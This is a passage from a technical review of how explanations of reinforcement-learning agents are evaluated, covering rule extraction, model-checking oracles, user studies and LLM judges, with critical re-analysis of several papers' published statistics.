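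The training examples also teach the explainer to write plausible reasons. o1-mini wrote the preferred explanations for the true action and the rejected ones for a randomly chosen wrong action. It had no access to the policy's reasons, so the preferred explanations contain reasons that seemed to fit the action. Twelve people then rated a sample of the texts on a scale where the top mark meant natural and human-like. The rewards then favour the plausible reasons that point most clearly to the action.

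The explainer still has some value, because it has to infer the hidden action from the situation and so has learned something about how the policy behaves, much as a surrogate tree does. GPT-4o's success also makes it unlikely that the explainer and the proxies had developed a code that only they could interpret. But the comparison doesn't include GPT-4o reading the same situation without an explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

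People took part in only one of the prediction tests, which used mathematics problems. They inferred the answer from the explanations 89.2% of the time, against 63.5% for the best alternative. This shows that the explanations were clear, but the participants were predicting the answer to a problem rather than an agent's action. Yang and colleagues claim faithfulness only "from a functional and behavioral perspective".

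### Turning the explanation into rules

A reader fills gaps in an explanation with common sense, which makes it hard to know how much the explanation contributed. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by converting explanations into rules that a program follows to choose actions. They tested this on MountainCar, Lunar Lander, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and a simulated telephone network in which agents tilt the antennas of seven base stations.

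One method records about 10,000 steps by a trained agent and replaces each number in the state with a level, such as "low" or "high". When a user asks "When will you uptilt?", a language model translates the question into a database query that selects the relevant steps. A clustering algorithm groups similar states, drops the rare ones and lists what the remaining states in each group have in common. A template turns the list into a sentence, for example that the agent takes this action when interference is below medium and throughput is low, or when another set of conditions holds.

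Each set of conditions then becomes a rule, with a weight for each action. In the version that worked best, the weight is the share of times that the agent took that action under those conditions. Suppose the car is on the left and moving fast in 200 recorded steps, and the agent pushed right in 150 of them, left in 30 and not at all in 20. The weights are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so the program pushes right, which matches the agent's action in 75% of these steps. In a state that no rule covers, the program uses the rule with the nearest conditions.

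Terra and colleagues tried three language models as writers, two versions of DeepSeek and one of Mixtral, and found that they left out some of the information and presented the observations badly, though they give no figures. In the final system the language model only interprets questions, so the results below measure the clustering and the templates, not whether a language model can describe a policy accurately. The failed attempt is slight evidence that it can't.

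After Terra and colleagues adjusted the boundaries between levels, the rules matched the agent's recorded action 80.88% of the time on average across the environments, and 93.66% of the time in MountainCar. The rules did much worse in Lunar Lander, where accuracy with only two levels per feature averaged 41.4%, rising to 49.0% with better boundaries. Random choice among the four actions would give 25%.

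Rules can have high overall accuracy and still often miss a particular action. In MountainCar, two-level rules matched 87.9% of all steps but reproduced only 62.7% of each action's occurrences, averaged across actions, so they must have missed at least one of the less common actions much of the time. The adjusted five-level rules raised that average to 92.41%, but they needed an average of 18.7 sets of conditions, which is a lot for someone to keep in mind.

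All these figures come from the steps used to produce the rules, so accuracy on new games could be lower. This is a bigger concern for the adjusted versions, because the adjustments were chosen to improve the match on those steps.

Terra and colleagues then ran the rules in the environments. In MountainCar, the adjusted rules scored −63.40, where −100 means the car never reached the top, so they succeeded at least some of the time. In CartPole, two-level rules matched the agent in 73.2% of steps but earned only 17.4% of the highest score. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes in critical states can ruin a whole game. Even if rules matched the agent on 94% of moves, with independent errors, they would match it for 50 moves in a row only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰).

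It is tempting to read a good score in the environment as a sign that the explanation describes the agent well. The antenna results show why it isn't:

| Controller | Same action as the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 11.08 |
| Two-level rules, adjusted to reduce overlaps | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's 2017 method | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Six-level rules, adjusted for accuracy | 80.2% | 10.10 |

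The rules that copied the agent least accurately earned the most reward, about 98% of the agent's own. In MountainCar, too, six-level rules matched the agent more often than two-level ones (90.5% against 87.9%) but did clearly worse at the task. Reward measures how well the rules do the task, not how closely they match the agent. In the corridor, the rule "step towards the coin" would earn as much as the agent that always steps right, or more if someone moved the coin.

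The environment test is more useful for deciding whether to replace the network with a readable controller, as Rudin advises. For the antennas, using the two-level rules would reduce the reward by about 2%.

The method could also measure what a language model leaves out of an explanation. One model would write the explanation from the same list of conditions, and a second would turn the text back into rules. If the original rules match the agent in 80% of steps and the recovered rules match it in 65%, the 15-point drop comes from writing the explanation or from turning it back into rules. A person could do the second step for a sample of explanations to help show which.

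### The same score for different networks

Each of these tests compares a predicted action with the agent's actual one. If a reader can predict the agent's actions well in altered states only with the explanation, the explanation conveys something true about how the agent behaves, at least in states like those.

The comparison covers the network's actions, not how it computed them. On the five-job task, an explanation would therefore get the same score for each of the 82 taxi networks that behaved identically, even if it described the computation in only some of them.

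A correct account of the computation could also fail to improve a reader's predictions. "The move followed from unit 212 exceeding its threshold" might be right, but it won't help a reader who doesn't know what makes unit 212 respond. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which people or language models do the predicting. That holds if "faithful" means good for predicting outputs, which this report calls behavioural fidelity. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation.

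Testing on altered states doesn't remove the problem. For the Pac-Man network that only counts visible pellets, the explanation "it avoids ghosts" would still show a large gain in any maze where ghosts cover pellets.

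## Grading explanations against exact answers from model checking

An explanation can predict an agent's moves and still be wrong about the task. "It keeps away from danger" predicts the moves of a Pac-Man that runs from every ghost, but it is false when the ghost is frightened and therefore harmless. A grader has to know the facts of the game to catch this kind of error. In a small enough task, a model checker can calculate those facts exactly. Gross and Spieker use one to grade language models automatically. Software testers call such a source of correct answers an oracle.

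### Exact values from a formal model

A probabilistic model checker calculates its answers from a model of the system, whereas a simulation runs the system many times and counts the outcomes. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that programs with random choices worked correctly. Engineers have since applied it to Bluetooth, airbags and pacemakers.

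The user starts by writing a formal model, which lists the variables, the actions and the probability of each outcome. From this the model checker works out every state that can occur. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model checker that Gross and Spieker use, take the children's board game Orchard as their example. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives, and the full game has about 22,500 states. The user then asks a question in a formal notation. For example,

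P_max=? [F goal]

asks for the highest probability, over all possible policies, of eventually (F) reaching a goal state.

Gross and Spieker's test uses three numbers:

- V(s) is the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from state s.
- Q(s,a) is that probability if the agent first takes action a and then plays as well as possible.
- D(s), the danger, is the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s.

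The first two depend on each other:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)  and  V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

Here P(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V is 1 at the goal. Q is the same action value as before, for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting (γ = 1).

Suppose that in state s the agent can go right or down. Right reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and a hole with probability 0.2. Down leads to a state from which the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a hole. Then Q(s, right) = 0.8, Q(s, down) = 0.9, V(s) = 0.9 and D(s) = 0.1. A grader can mark the explanation "it went right because right is the safest move" as false without judging how it sounds, because going right doubles the risk of ending in a hole from 0.1 to 0.2.

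Suppose this agent learned with a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Going right is then worth 0.8. Going down takes one step longer, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the agent goes right. A true explanation would be that the agent gives up some safety to reach the goal sooner, but none of Gross and Spieker's questions has that as its answer. Their oracle would also reject "right is the best action", although going right maximises the discounted reward the agent was trained on.

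A discount factor of 0.8 is unusually low. At the more common 0.99, down would be worth 0.891 and the agent would take it. But a long enough detour would make the agent prefer the risky route again. With 12 extra steps, for example, the safer route would be worth 0.9 × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.798.

### Ten kinds of question

An explanation can mention almost anything, so Gross and Spieker first define ten kinds of question. These differ by object (the state itself or the actions available there), scope (one state or a set of states) and mode (judging one thing or comparing two). Gross and Spieker also score each possible case for difficulty, so that they can use a limited number of tests mainly on the hard ones.

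| Question | Source of the correct answer | A case scores as hard if |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | V(s) | V(s) is close to ½ |
| Must every successful run pass through this state? | A second check with the state turned into a trap | Many shortest paths run through it |
| Which action is best? | Highest Q | Few actions are best |
| Which action is worst? | Lowest Q | Few actions are worst |
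| How do all the actions rank? | Order of the Q values | Two values are close |
| Does this set contain a state that every successful run must pass through? | As for a single state | One member lies on many shortest paths |
| Does this set contain a dead end? | Whether any V(s) is 0 | The lowest V(s) is close to 0 |
| Which of two states is more promising? | Higher V | The two values are close |
| Which of two states is safer? | Lower D | The two values are close |
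| Which of two states must every successful run pass through? | As for a single state | The wrong one lies on many shortest paths |

Gross and Spieker define a bottleneck as a state that every successful run must pass through. To test for one, they change the model so that no run can leave the state. If the probability of reaching the goal from the start falls to 0, the state is a bottleneck.

The difficulty scores, written δ, are simple formulas. Three of them are:

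- for the probability of success, δ = 1 − 2|V(s) − ½|
- for the best action, δ = 1 − (number of best actions ÷ number of available actions)
- for the ranking, δ = 1 − (smallest gap between neighbouring Q values)

In the example above these come to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the same state is easy for one question and hard for another. The ranking formula gives two equally good actions the maximum difficulty of 1, because the gap between them is 0, even though the grader accepts tied actions in either order. If all four actions in a state were equally good, the formula would rate the state as hard as possible, although any ranking of them would be correct.

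The test then runs in four steps:

1. The model checker calculates V, Q and, where needed, D for every reachable state.
2. A program generates cases for each kind of question and keeps the most difficult. For the yes-or-no questions, it first balances the cases between the two answers.
3. A template turns each case into a prompt, which the language model answers in a fixed format.
4. A program compares the answer with the model checker's result.

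In the printed sample prompt, the language model must rank up, down, left and right, given the agent's position in a 5×5 grid with an exit and a trap. The prompt leaves out whether the agent can slip, which could change the correct ranking, because moving past the trap is risky only if the agent might slide into it. In an earlier study, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb told the language models that a move on Frozen Lake succeeds with probability 0.33. When a prompt omits such a number, the omission may cause a wrong answer. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that rewording a prompt can shift the scores.

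The study measures knowledge that a language model could use in an explanation, but it includes no trained agent and no written explanations. A language model that picks the right action from a list might still write something false about that action, and the test would not detect this.

### Scores and what they rest on

Gross and Spieker tested three open-weight language models on seven tasks: Frozen Lake, the wolf-goat-cabbage river crossing, the water-jug puzzle, a delivery task called Transporter, a simple stock market, job scheduling and dam control. They planned 20 cases for each kind of question and ran each case once.

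Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, averaged 0.85. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.70, random answers 0.51 and the small Gemma 3 1B 0.43. Qwen3.5's scores varied widely by task, from 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on the water jugs to 0.74 on the dam and 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. On job scheduling, it named a best action in 25% of cases, compared with 30% for random answers.

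The river crossing and the water jugs are classic puzzles, so Qwen's training data may include many solutions to them. They also involve no chance, whereas the scheduling and dam tasks have random job durations and water inflows, which makes the arithmetic harder. The results can't separate these two explanations, but rerunning the puzzles with disguised names and altered rules would help.

The published table also raises doubts about how the answers were marked. According to the paper, a stated probability is correct only if it equals V(s). A random number between 0 and 1 would then almost never be correct, but random answers score between 0.45 and 0.75 on this question. Gemma 3 1B scores 0.99 on it in Transporter, which pass-or-fail marking of 20 cases can't produce, since one failure already lowers the score to 0.95. The figures fit a rule with partial credit:

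score = 1 − |p − V(s)|

where p is the answer. Under this rule random answers would average 0.5 when V(s) is 0 or 1, and 0.75 when it is ½. The actual averages for random answers are 0.45 to 0.48 in five of the tasks and 0.73 and 0.75 in the other two.

Partial credit is sensible because, as Volk and colleagues point out, a model checker calculates probabilities up to some guaranteed precision, so a strict equality test could fail an answer of 0.82 when the value is 0.8235. But with partial credit, Gross and Spieker's statement that Qwen "passes 85% of test cases" can't be literally true. A language model could also score close to 1 by always answering ½ if the states selected for the test have V(s) close to ½. The ranking scores seem to include partial credit too. Leaving out these two kinds of question lowers every average by less than 0.05 and doesn't change the order of the models.

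The number of cases is a more serious problem. In four of the tasks, every score for "which state is more promising?" and "which state is safer?" is exactly 0 or 1. That holds even for random answers, which would land somewhere near half if there were 20 pairs. Each of these scores therefore almost certainly rests on a single pair. The average for a task gives every kind of question equal weight, so one pair can change it by a tenth or a seventh. On the eight pairs in question, random answers happened to be right six times and Gemma 3 1B once. Dropping these pairs and recalculating from the published table gives:

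| Source of the answers | Published average | Average without the single pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The two larger models still do much better than guessing. Gross and Spieker also report that the smallest model does worse than guessing because it commits to wrong answers, but that result no longer holds.

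Gross and Spieker's evidence that selecting cases by difficulty score yields harder ones is also weak. They compared scores on the selected cases with scores on randomly drawn ones, for each kind of question, task and source of answers. Scores were lower on the selected cases in 75 of these 220 comparisons, higher in 61 and the same in 84. A one-sided test gave p = 0.035, and they call the effect modest. A quarter of the comparisons involve random answers, and for the three language models alone, scores were lower on the selected cases 48 times and higher 42 times, which is close to even.

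Random answers to the best-action question scored lower on the selected cases than on randomly drawn states in all seven tasks, averaging 0.33 instead of 0.64, because the difficulty score favours states with few correct actions. Gross and Spieker are therefore wrong, for this question, to say that selecting cases can't affect random answers because their expected score depends only on the answer format. The lower random score is a good reason to select cases, though not the one they give. In the stock market task, random answers were always right on randomly drawn states, so practically any action must have been acceptable there and the question tested nothing. On the selected states, random answers were right 40% of the time.

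The hardest questions were finding a dead end in a set (0.59 on average), naming the worst action (0.60) and finding a bottleneck in a set (0.63). The easiest was picking the bottleneck out of two states (0.72). These averages include the random answers, which makes questions with many possible answers look harder. The three language models alone averaged 0.63 on dead ends, against 0.49 for guessing, and 0.65 on the worst action, against 0.44 for guessing. Dead ends therefore look like the greater weakness. On the selected cases, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.50 on dead ends in all seven tasks, the same score it would get by always giving the same answer. The bottleneck questions are hard to compare with the rest because only Frozen Lake and the river crossing have bottlenecks.

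### Whether a faithful explainer has to pass

Gross and Spieker argue that their test is relevant to every policy because any explanation breaks down into claims about the environment, such as that an action is suboptimal or a state is unsafe. A language model that gets these claims wrong therefore can't faithfully explain any policy, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation.

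The argument works for explanations that justify a move, but not for those that describe what the agent responds to. "It went right because right is the safest move" depends on which move is safest. "It always steps right" accurately describes the corridor agent that ignores the coin, and an explainer that had seen the agent's rule could write that sentence without knowing which action was best or which cells were dead ends. Similarly, GPT-4 could recognise a Search agent from its decision path in the search-and-rescue experiment without working out the best way to play.

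If explanations are graded against optimal play, a correct answer about a suboptimal agent can count as a mistake. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained an agent to maintain three bridges for 20 years. Each year it decides whether to leave each bridge alone, do minor or major maintenance, or replace it, paying from a budget that refills every four years. The model checker found that the best policy never lets a bridge fail or fall into poor condition. This agent lets a bridge fail with probability 0.0355, and lets at least one fall into poor condition in 36% of runs. If asked how dangerous the starting state is, an explainer that had studied the agent's records might answer "about 4%", but it would be marked wrong because the answer under optimal play is 0.

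So a language model needs to pass the test only if its explanations use words like "safest" or "best" in the oracle's sense. Language models tend to add such words, and a model that can't tell which moves are safe will often misuse them. A low score is therefore a good reason for caution, even though it doesn't rule out a faithful explanation.

Even when the agent is optimal, a high score is limited evidence that an explanation describes how the agent chooses. In another case study, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained an agent on a model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. Simulated patients survive with a probability between 0.633 and 0.8751, depending on the policy, and the agent achieved the maximum. Yet in 93.4% of states, the input that most affected its choice was the amount of fluid given in the previous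 four hours. Gross suggests that the agent may just be continuing or adjusting the last dose. An explainer could correctly write that fluids gave a patient the best chance of survival and still miss what the network was using.

### Asking about this agent

The same method can answer questions about one particular agent, as it did in the repair of the cleaning robot. From the chain of states that the policy produces, called a Markov chain, the model checker can calculate the probability that this agent reaches the goal, written Vᵖ(s), and the probability that it reaches an unsafe state, Dᵖ(s). (The superscript p stands for the policy.)

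Suppose the agent in the example plays badly after going down and reaches the goal from there with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. Going right leads to the goal with probability 0.8, so "Right is the safest move" is true for this agent, although it was false under optimal play.

Such a gap occurs in Frozen Lake. When Gross and colleagues had language models choose the moves, Mistral 7B never fell into the water, but it visited only four squares, and the shortest route to the goal crosses seven. A policy can avoid the water forever by never trying to reach the goal, so the danger D at the start is 0. A trained agent on the same lake fell in with probability 0.18. Calling the start risky for the trained agent would be fair, but it would count as an error on a question about D.

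Gross and Spieker note that questions about a fixed policy fit their scheme, but they report no tests of that kind. One could work as follows:

1. Train an agent and build its Markov chain.
2. For each action that the agent doesn't take, also build the states that would follow if it took that action once and then returned to its policy.
3. Calculate the agent's own values, alongside those for optimal play.
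4. Give the language model the records or decision path that it would have in normal use, and ask what this agent will achieve.
5. Report separately the cases where the two sets of values give different answers.

The cases in step 5 would be the most informative, because a language model that assumes a typical, competent agent would do well where the two sets of values agree and fail where they differ, as GPT-4 did with the ambiguous Search states.

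Model checking can also test claims about what an agent responds to. In the bridge study, Gross changed the policy's input but not the bridges themselves. When the policy always received a date in the last four years of the plan, the probability of a failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. This supports the explanation that the agent neglects maintenance near the end because there is little time left for a failure to reduce its reward. Rounding the condition of bridge 1 to three levels made almost no difference (0.03542 against 0.03547), so the agent's safety record does not depend on receiving that bridge's exact rating.

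Another test examined whether the agent had learned to use up its budget just before the refill, when unspent money is lost. A sensible manager would do so, which makes "It spent more because the budget was about to refill" a very plausible explanation. Gross changed the policy's input so that every step appeared to be in the last year of the budget period. The probability of ever running out of money was lower than when every step appeared to be in either of the two middle years. He concludes that the agent hasn't learned to take advantage of the refill. The evidence is weak, since all these probabilities are below five in a million, but a language model reasoning from common sense would probably not have considered that the agent might not have learned this.

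*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a system that answers users' questions about teams of trained agents, such as why two robots don't clear an obstacle before one of them fights a fire alone. The system builds a model from recorded runs of the team and checks whether the order of events that the user describes can occur. If it finds no such run, it samples more behaviour, concentrating on runs that come close. If it still finds none, it answers that the team won't do this and gives the reasons, such as a task that needs two robots. Because the model comes from samples, that answer is correct only with high probability. The system writes its explanations from templates, but its answers could be used equally well to grade a language model's explanations.

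As with the taxi networks, though, agents that behave identically have the same Markov chain, so any question about the chain has the same answer for all of them.

### Small models of large problems

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the task. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the tool used in the bridge and sepsis studies, measured this with an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10×10 grid, the task has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions between them, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. With the policy fixed, only 29 million transitions remained, and the check succeeded. On a 12×12 grid, the check failed even with the policy fixed.

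Fixing the policy reduces the number of states much more in some tasks than in others. A taxi task shrank from 8,576 states to 252, and the bridge task from 156,579 to about 28,000. Questions about optimal play need the whole task, so Gross and Spieker's version of the test reaches its limit on smaller tasks than a version about one agent would. Asking what would happen after moves the agent doesn't make adds states back, which removes part of that advantage.

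Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. Compact representations have handled models of Bluetooth with more than 10 billion states, but they rely on the models being highly regular. Statistical model checking simulates many runs and estimates the answer with a margin of error. It works best on systems with no choices left open and a limited time span, such as a fixed policy in a game of limited length. For the bridge agent, 10,000 simulated runs would estimate the risk of failure to within about 0.4 percentage points. That would be precise enough to grade most statements in an explanation, but not a claim that two actions are equally safe.

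The tool also requires a limited set of separate states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. Someone has to write the formal model, and the answers are exact only for that model. Gross made up some of the rates at which his bridges deteriorate, so the 3.55% risk is not an estimate for real bridges. The sepsis model sorts patients into 716 groups and reflects how hospitals treated them between 2001 and 2012. An explanation could match either model perfectly and still be wrong about an actual bridge or patient.

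Gross and Spieker suggest that a language model's scores on small tasks indicate how far to trust it where no formal model exists. The scores are likely to carry over somewhat, since a language model that can't find a dead end among a few dozen states probably won't find one in a factory. But Qwen's scores on seven small tasks ranged from 0.59 to 0.99, so its average doesn't reliably predict how it would score on another task. It did worst on job scheduling and the dam, which are closer to industrial uses than the puzzles are.

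## What ratings by people and by language models show

Model checking needs a small task and a formal model of it, but anyone can read an explanation and judge it. Researchers have collected judgements from ordinary readers, experts and other language models, with those from language models costing the least.

### A study with 29 participants

Zhang and colleagues showed 29 people, mainly university students, animations of the search-and-rescue game. In the prediction task, participants guessed an agent's next move, read an explanation and guessed again. In the comparison task, participants read two explanations of the same move and rated on a five-point scale which was more helpful. In both tasks, participants also marked anything in the explanations they thought was false.

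There were four kinds of explanation. A language model wrote the first kind from the surrogate tree's decision path and the second from sample state-action pairs. The third contained only the template's sentences for the path, and a human expert wrote the fourth.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct guess are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. According to its main text, the odds with a path-based explanation were 4.0 times the odds with no explanation and 14.2 times the odds with a pair-based explanation.

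Together, these two ratios imply that the pair-based explanations were worse than no explanation, multiplying the odds of being right by about 4.0 ÷ 14.2 = 0.28. If people were right half the time on their own, they would be right 80% of the time with the path-based explanations and 22% with the pair-based ones.

That could have happened, because the instructions asked participants for the next move "according to the explanation", and GPT-4 often mistook a searching agent for a rescuer when it had only the pairs. A participant who trusted the explanation would then have predicted the wrong move. The main text's figure for the template sentences is harder to believe. If it is correct, these sentences did even more harm (4.0 ÷ 18.1 = 0.22), although they only list features of the state.

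The paper's appendix attaches the same three ratios to different comparisons:

| Path-based explanations compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Pair-based explanations | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template sentences | 18.1 | 4.0 |

In the appendix's version, the pair-based explanations multiply the odds by 0.78 (14.2 ÷ 18.1), which is close to no effect, and the template sentences multiply them by about 3.5. All these divisions give only rough estimates, because the ratios appear to come from separate regressions.

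The appendix is probably right. According to the figure's caption, Zhang and colleagues scaled down the guesses made without an explanation by a factor of four, so there must have been about four times as many of these as of any other kind. A comparison with more data usually has a smaller standard error, and the ratio of 14.2 has the smallest of the three. The comparison with no explanation also has the smallest standard error in the paper's other regressions on these guesses.

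In both versions, path-based explanations helped people predict the agent's behaviour and pair-based ones did not. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 11 for the ratio of 4.0 and 6 to 33 for the ratio of 14.2. Some of the gain over no explanation could come from seeing the same situation a second time, but that can't explain the gap between the two kinds of explanation, since participants read both before a second guess.

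### What the participants preferred

Participants did not clearly prefer the explanations that helped them. In 81 comparisons between path-based and pair-based explanations, the effect size was 0.06 and the result was not significant (p = 0.28). Participants strongly preferred the path-based explanations to the template sentences (effect size 0.71). The claim in the paper's introduction that laypeople prefer its explanations to those of the baseline methods is therefore true only for the template.

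In follow-up interviews, some participants said they had noticed that a pair-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it at least as highly as the other one, because it could have been true of an agent with a different policy. They were rating plausibility, although the question was about understanding this agent's next action.

Similarly, participants preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones (effect size 0.41, p < 0.001), but there was no significant difference in how well they predicted the next move with each.

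### Results that were not significant

Zhang and colleagues treat that last result as support for the hypothesis that their explanations work as well as an expert's. The support is weak because their test uses only the cases in which a participant guessed right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other, and there were only 16 of these. The reported p = 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, but they don't report which kind of explanation led to more correct guesses.

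With 16 cases, only a split of 13 to 3 or wider is significant at the usual 5% level. If the expert's explanation really were better in three out of four such cases, the test would still miss the difference about 60% of the time. To show that two kinds of explanation are equally good, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference they are willing to ignore and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

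The same problem affects the most practically important finding, that people "cannot reliably detect hallucinations". The odds that a participant marked an explanation as false were 1.62 times as high when it contained a hallucination, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.61). The 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 10, so the data are compatible both with people being quite good at spotting hallucinations and with their marking sound explanations as false more often than hallucinated ones. Narrowing the interval to between 0.67 and 1.5 around a ratio of 1 would have required roughly 20 times as much data.

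The labels may also have measured different things in the two tasks. In the comparison task, participants saw what the agent did next, so they could catch a false reason. The tutorial's example is a medic who is supposedly heading to a victim but then walks past without helping. In the prediction task, participants could not see the later moves and were told to mark only incorrect facts. The analysis combined both tasks. If the reference labels included faulty reasoning in the prediction task, the analysis counted participants as missing errors they had been told to ignore.

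Zhang and colleagues recommend preventing hallucinations at the source, which is sensible even if readers can catch some of them. The study does not show how many a careful reader would catch.

### Summaries of a whole policy

*From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM, a system that writes global explanations. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent for a number of games, usually 50.
2. Turn each observation and action into a sentence with hand-written rules, and log the sentences with the rewards.
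3. If the log is too long for the language model, split it, summarise the parts and then summarise the summaries.
4. Have GPT-4 Turbo write several candidate summaries from the log.
5. Turn each candidate into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure its distance from the average of all the vectors.
6. Keep the candidate whose distance is in the middle of the ranking.

The last step is a compromise, because summaries near the average tend to be general and those far from it tend to be specific. The step can remove an unusual summary, but not a mistake that most of the candidates share.

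The researchers applied SySLLM to seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid games, and two in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. Three of the MiniGrid agents had to find a key and open a door. One had a wide view, one could see only a 3×3 area, and one moved at random. SySLLM described the random agent as having no clear strategy, so the language model did not attribute a purpose to every agent. The researchers made this easier by including the agent's rewards in the log and asking about randomness in the prompt.

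To check the summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video for each agent they were assigned and wrote their own summaries, following nearly the same instructions as the language model. Annotators then split all the summaries into individual claims and scored each claim 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Across eight agents, recall (the share of the experts' claims that SySLLM also made) averaged 0.840, and precision (the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted) averaged 0.839.

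These scores show good agreement, but precision, which the paper also uses to check for hallucinations, is not well suited to that purpose. An expert who had seen two minutes of play might reject a true claim about something rare in the 50 logged games. An expert might also accept a false claim that sounds right, especially since the experts saw SySLLM's claim before saying whether they agreed with any point they had not made themselves. All of the experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls". That claim may be a hallucination, but a video cannot show whether a network "checks" for anything.

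The reported agreement between the annotators is also a problem, because it rises from 70% before correcting for chance to 0.72 after. The correction can't raise agreement, so either one of the figures is wrong or the second counts near misses as partial agreement.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, includes the full summary for the agent with the wide view. The summary describes the agent's behaviour across 70 episodes, but the log had 50. The prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode, so the language model may have mistaken this for the number of episodes.

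A more serious error is that the summary describes this agent as having a "limited perception range" and suggests widening its field of vision, although it could already see everything in front of it. The short-sighted agent's summary makes almost the same point in almost the same words. The prompt probably encouraged this answer by asking the language model to work out the field of vision and warning that the agent might see only part of the grid. The two agents differed mainly in how far they could see, but a reader would not learn this from the summaries. The three experts each gave the wide-view agent's summary a precision of 0.864, but the published scores don't show whether they accepted the claim about limited perception.

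*From Actions to Words* also compares claims with performance figures. For example, it cites a 93% success rate as support for the claim that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent that went to the farther key could succeed just as often. In another game, it matches the claim that the agent "jumps" a gap in the lava with a 100% success rate, although MiniGrid agents have no jump action and walk through the gap. The word "jumps" may be the researchers' loose paraphrase, but the success rate could not have shown that it was wrong.

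### Text against video

In SySLLM's user study, 192 people compared its summaries with videos made by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The algorithm picks out clips around the states where the choice of action matters most, which it measures by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s,a) − min over a of Q(s,a)

Participants watched two minutes of ordinary play, then rated text and video summaries on eight statements, such as whether the summary was clear, accurate and useful. The text scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants preferred it overall. The mean strength of preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, which the paper interprets as a substantial preference for text. But participants seem to have rated how strongly they preferred whichever summary they had chosen. If so, the mean also includes how strongly the other quarter or so preferred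 the video.

The participants then saw either a text or a video summary and had to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, with p-values between 0.3 and 0.42, so a moderate advantage for either format is still possible. For the short-sighted agent, the text group was significantly more confident in its choices (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

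The comments suggest why the text was popular. One participant liked that it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. Another thought it revealed strategies and "code" behind the agent's behaviour, such as always turning right at a wall. The agent was a trained neural network, and nobody had written such a rule into it. The rule might still summarise the agent's moves well, but this participant mistook a description of its behaviour for an account of its computation.

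### GPT-4o with an answer key

Studies with people are slow, so Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. For each of 100 moves per game, they gave it three explanations in random order: one written from the decision path, one from state-action pairs and one without behavioural data. They also gave it a reference explanation, which a program could generate because the agents followed known scripts. GPT-4o ranked the three explanations on one criterion at a time, such as correctness or how well they identified the agent's goal.

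If the three kinds were equally good, each would come first a third of the time. Among GPT-4's explanations of Rescue agents, the path-based ones came first on correctness 50% of the time, the pair-based ones 29% and those without behavioural data 21%. The path-based explanations also did best in most other comparisons, including those where three other language models wrote the explanations and those with two altered prompt formats. But among GPT-4's explanations in Pac-Man, those without behavioural data came first on correctness 40% of the time and the path-based ones 32%, so the paper's claim that path-based explanations ranked highest in every game and for every model isn't quite true.

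The answer key makes these rankings more credible than a judge's unaided opinion, since GPT-4o mostly had to compare texts. But one explanation always ranks first, even if all three are wrong. The definition of correctness also allowed additional information that did not contradict the reference, so an explanation could include an invented detail that the reference didn't mention without being penalised.

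A trained network has no such key, so a judge has to rely on the environment's rules, another tool's analysis of the network, or the judge's own impression.

### Prompting, search and fine-tuning

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave their raters the first two of these. They trained agents for CartPole and Lunar Lander and had seven language models explain the agents' actions in 15 states per game. The prompts described the state, the action and how each engine or push affects motion. The prompts also included common mistakes and attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the network's choice.

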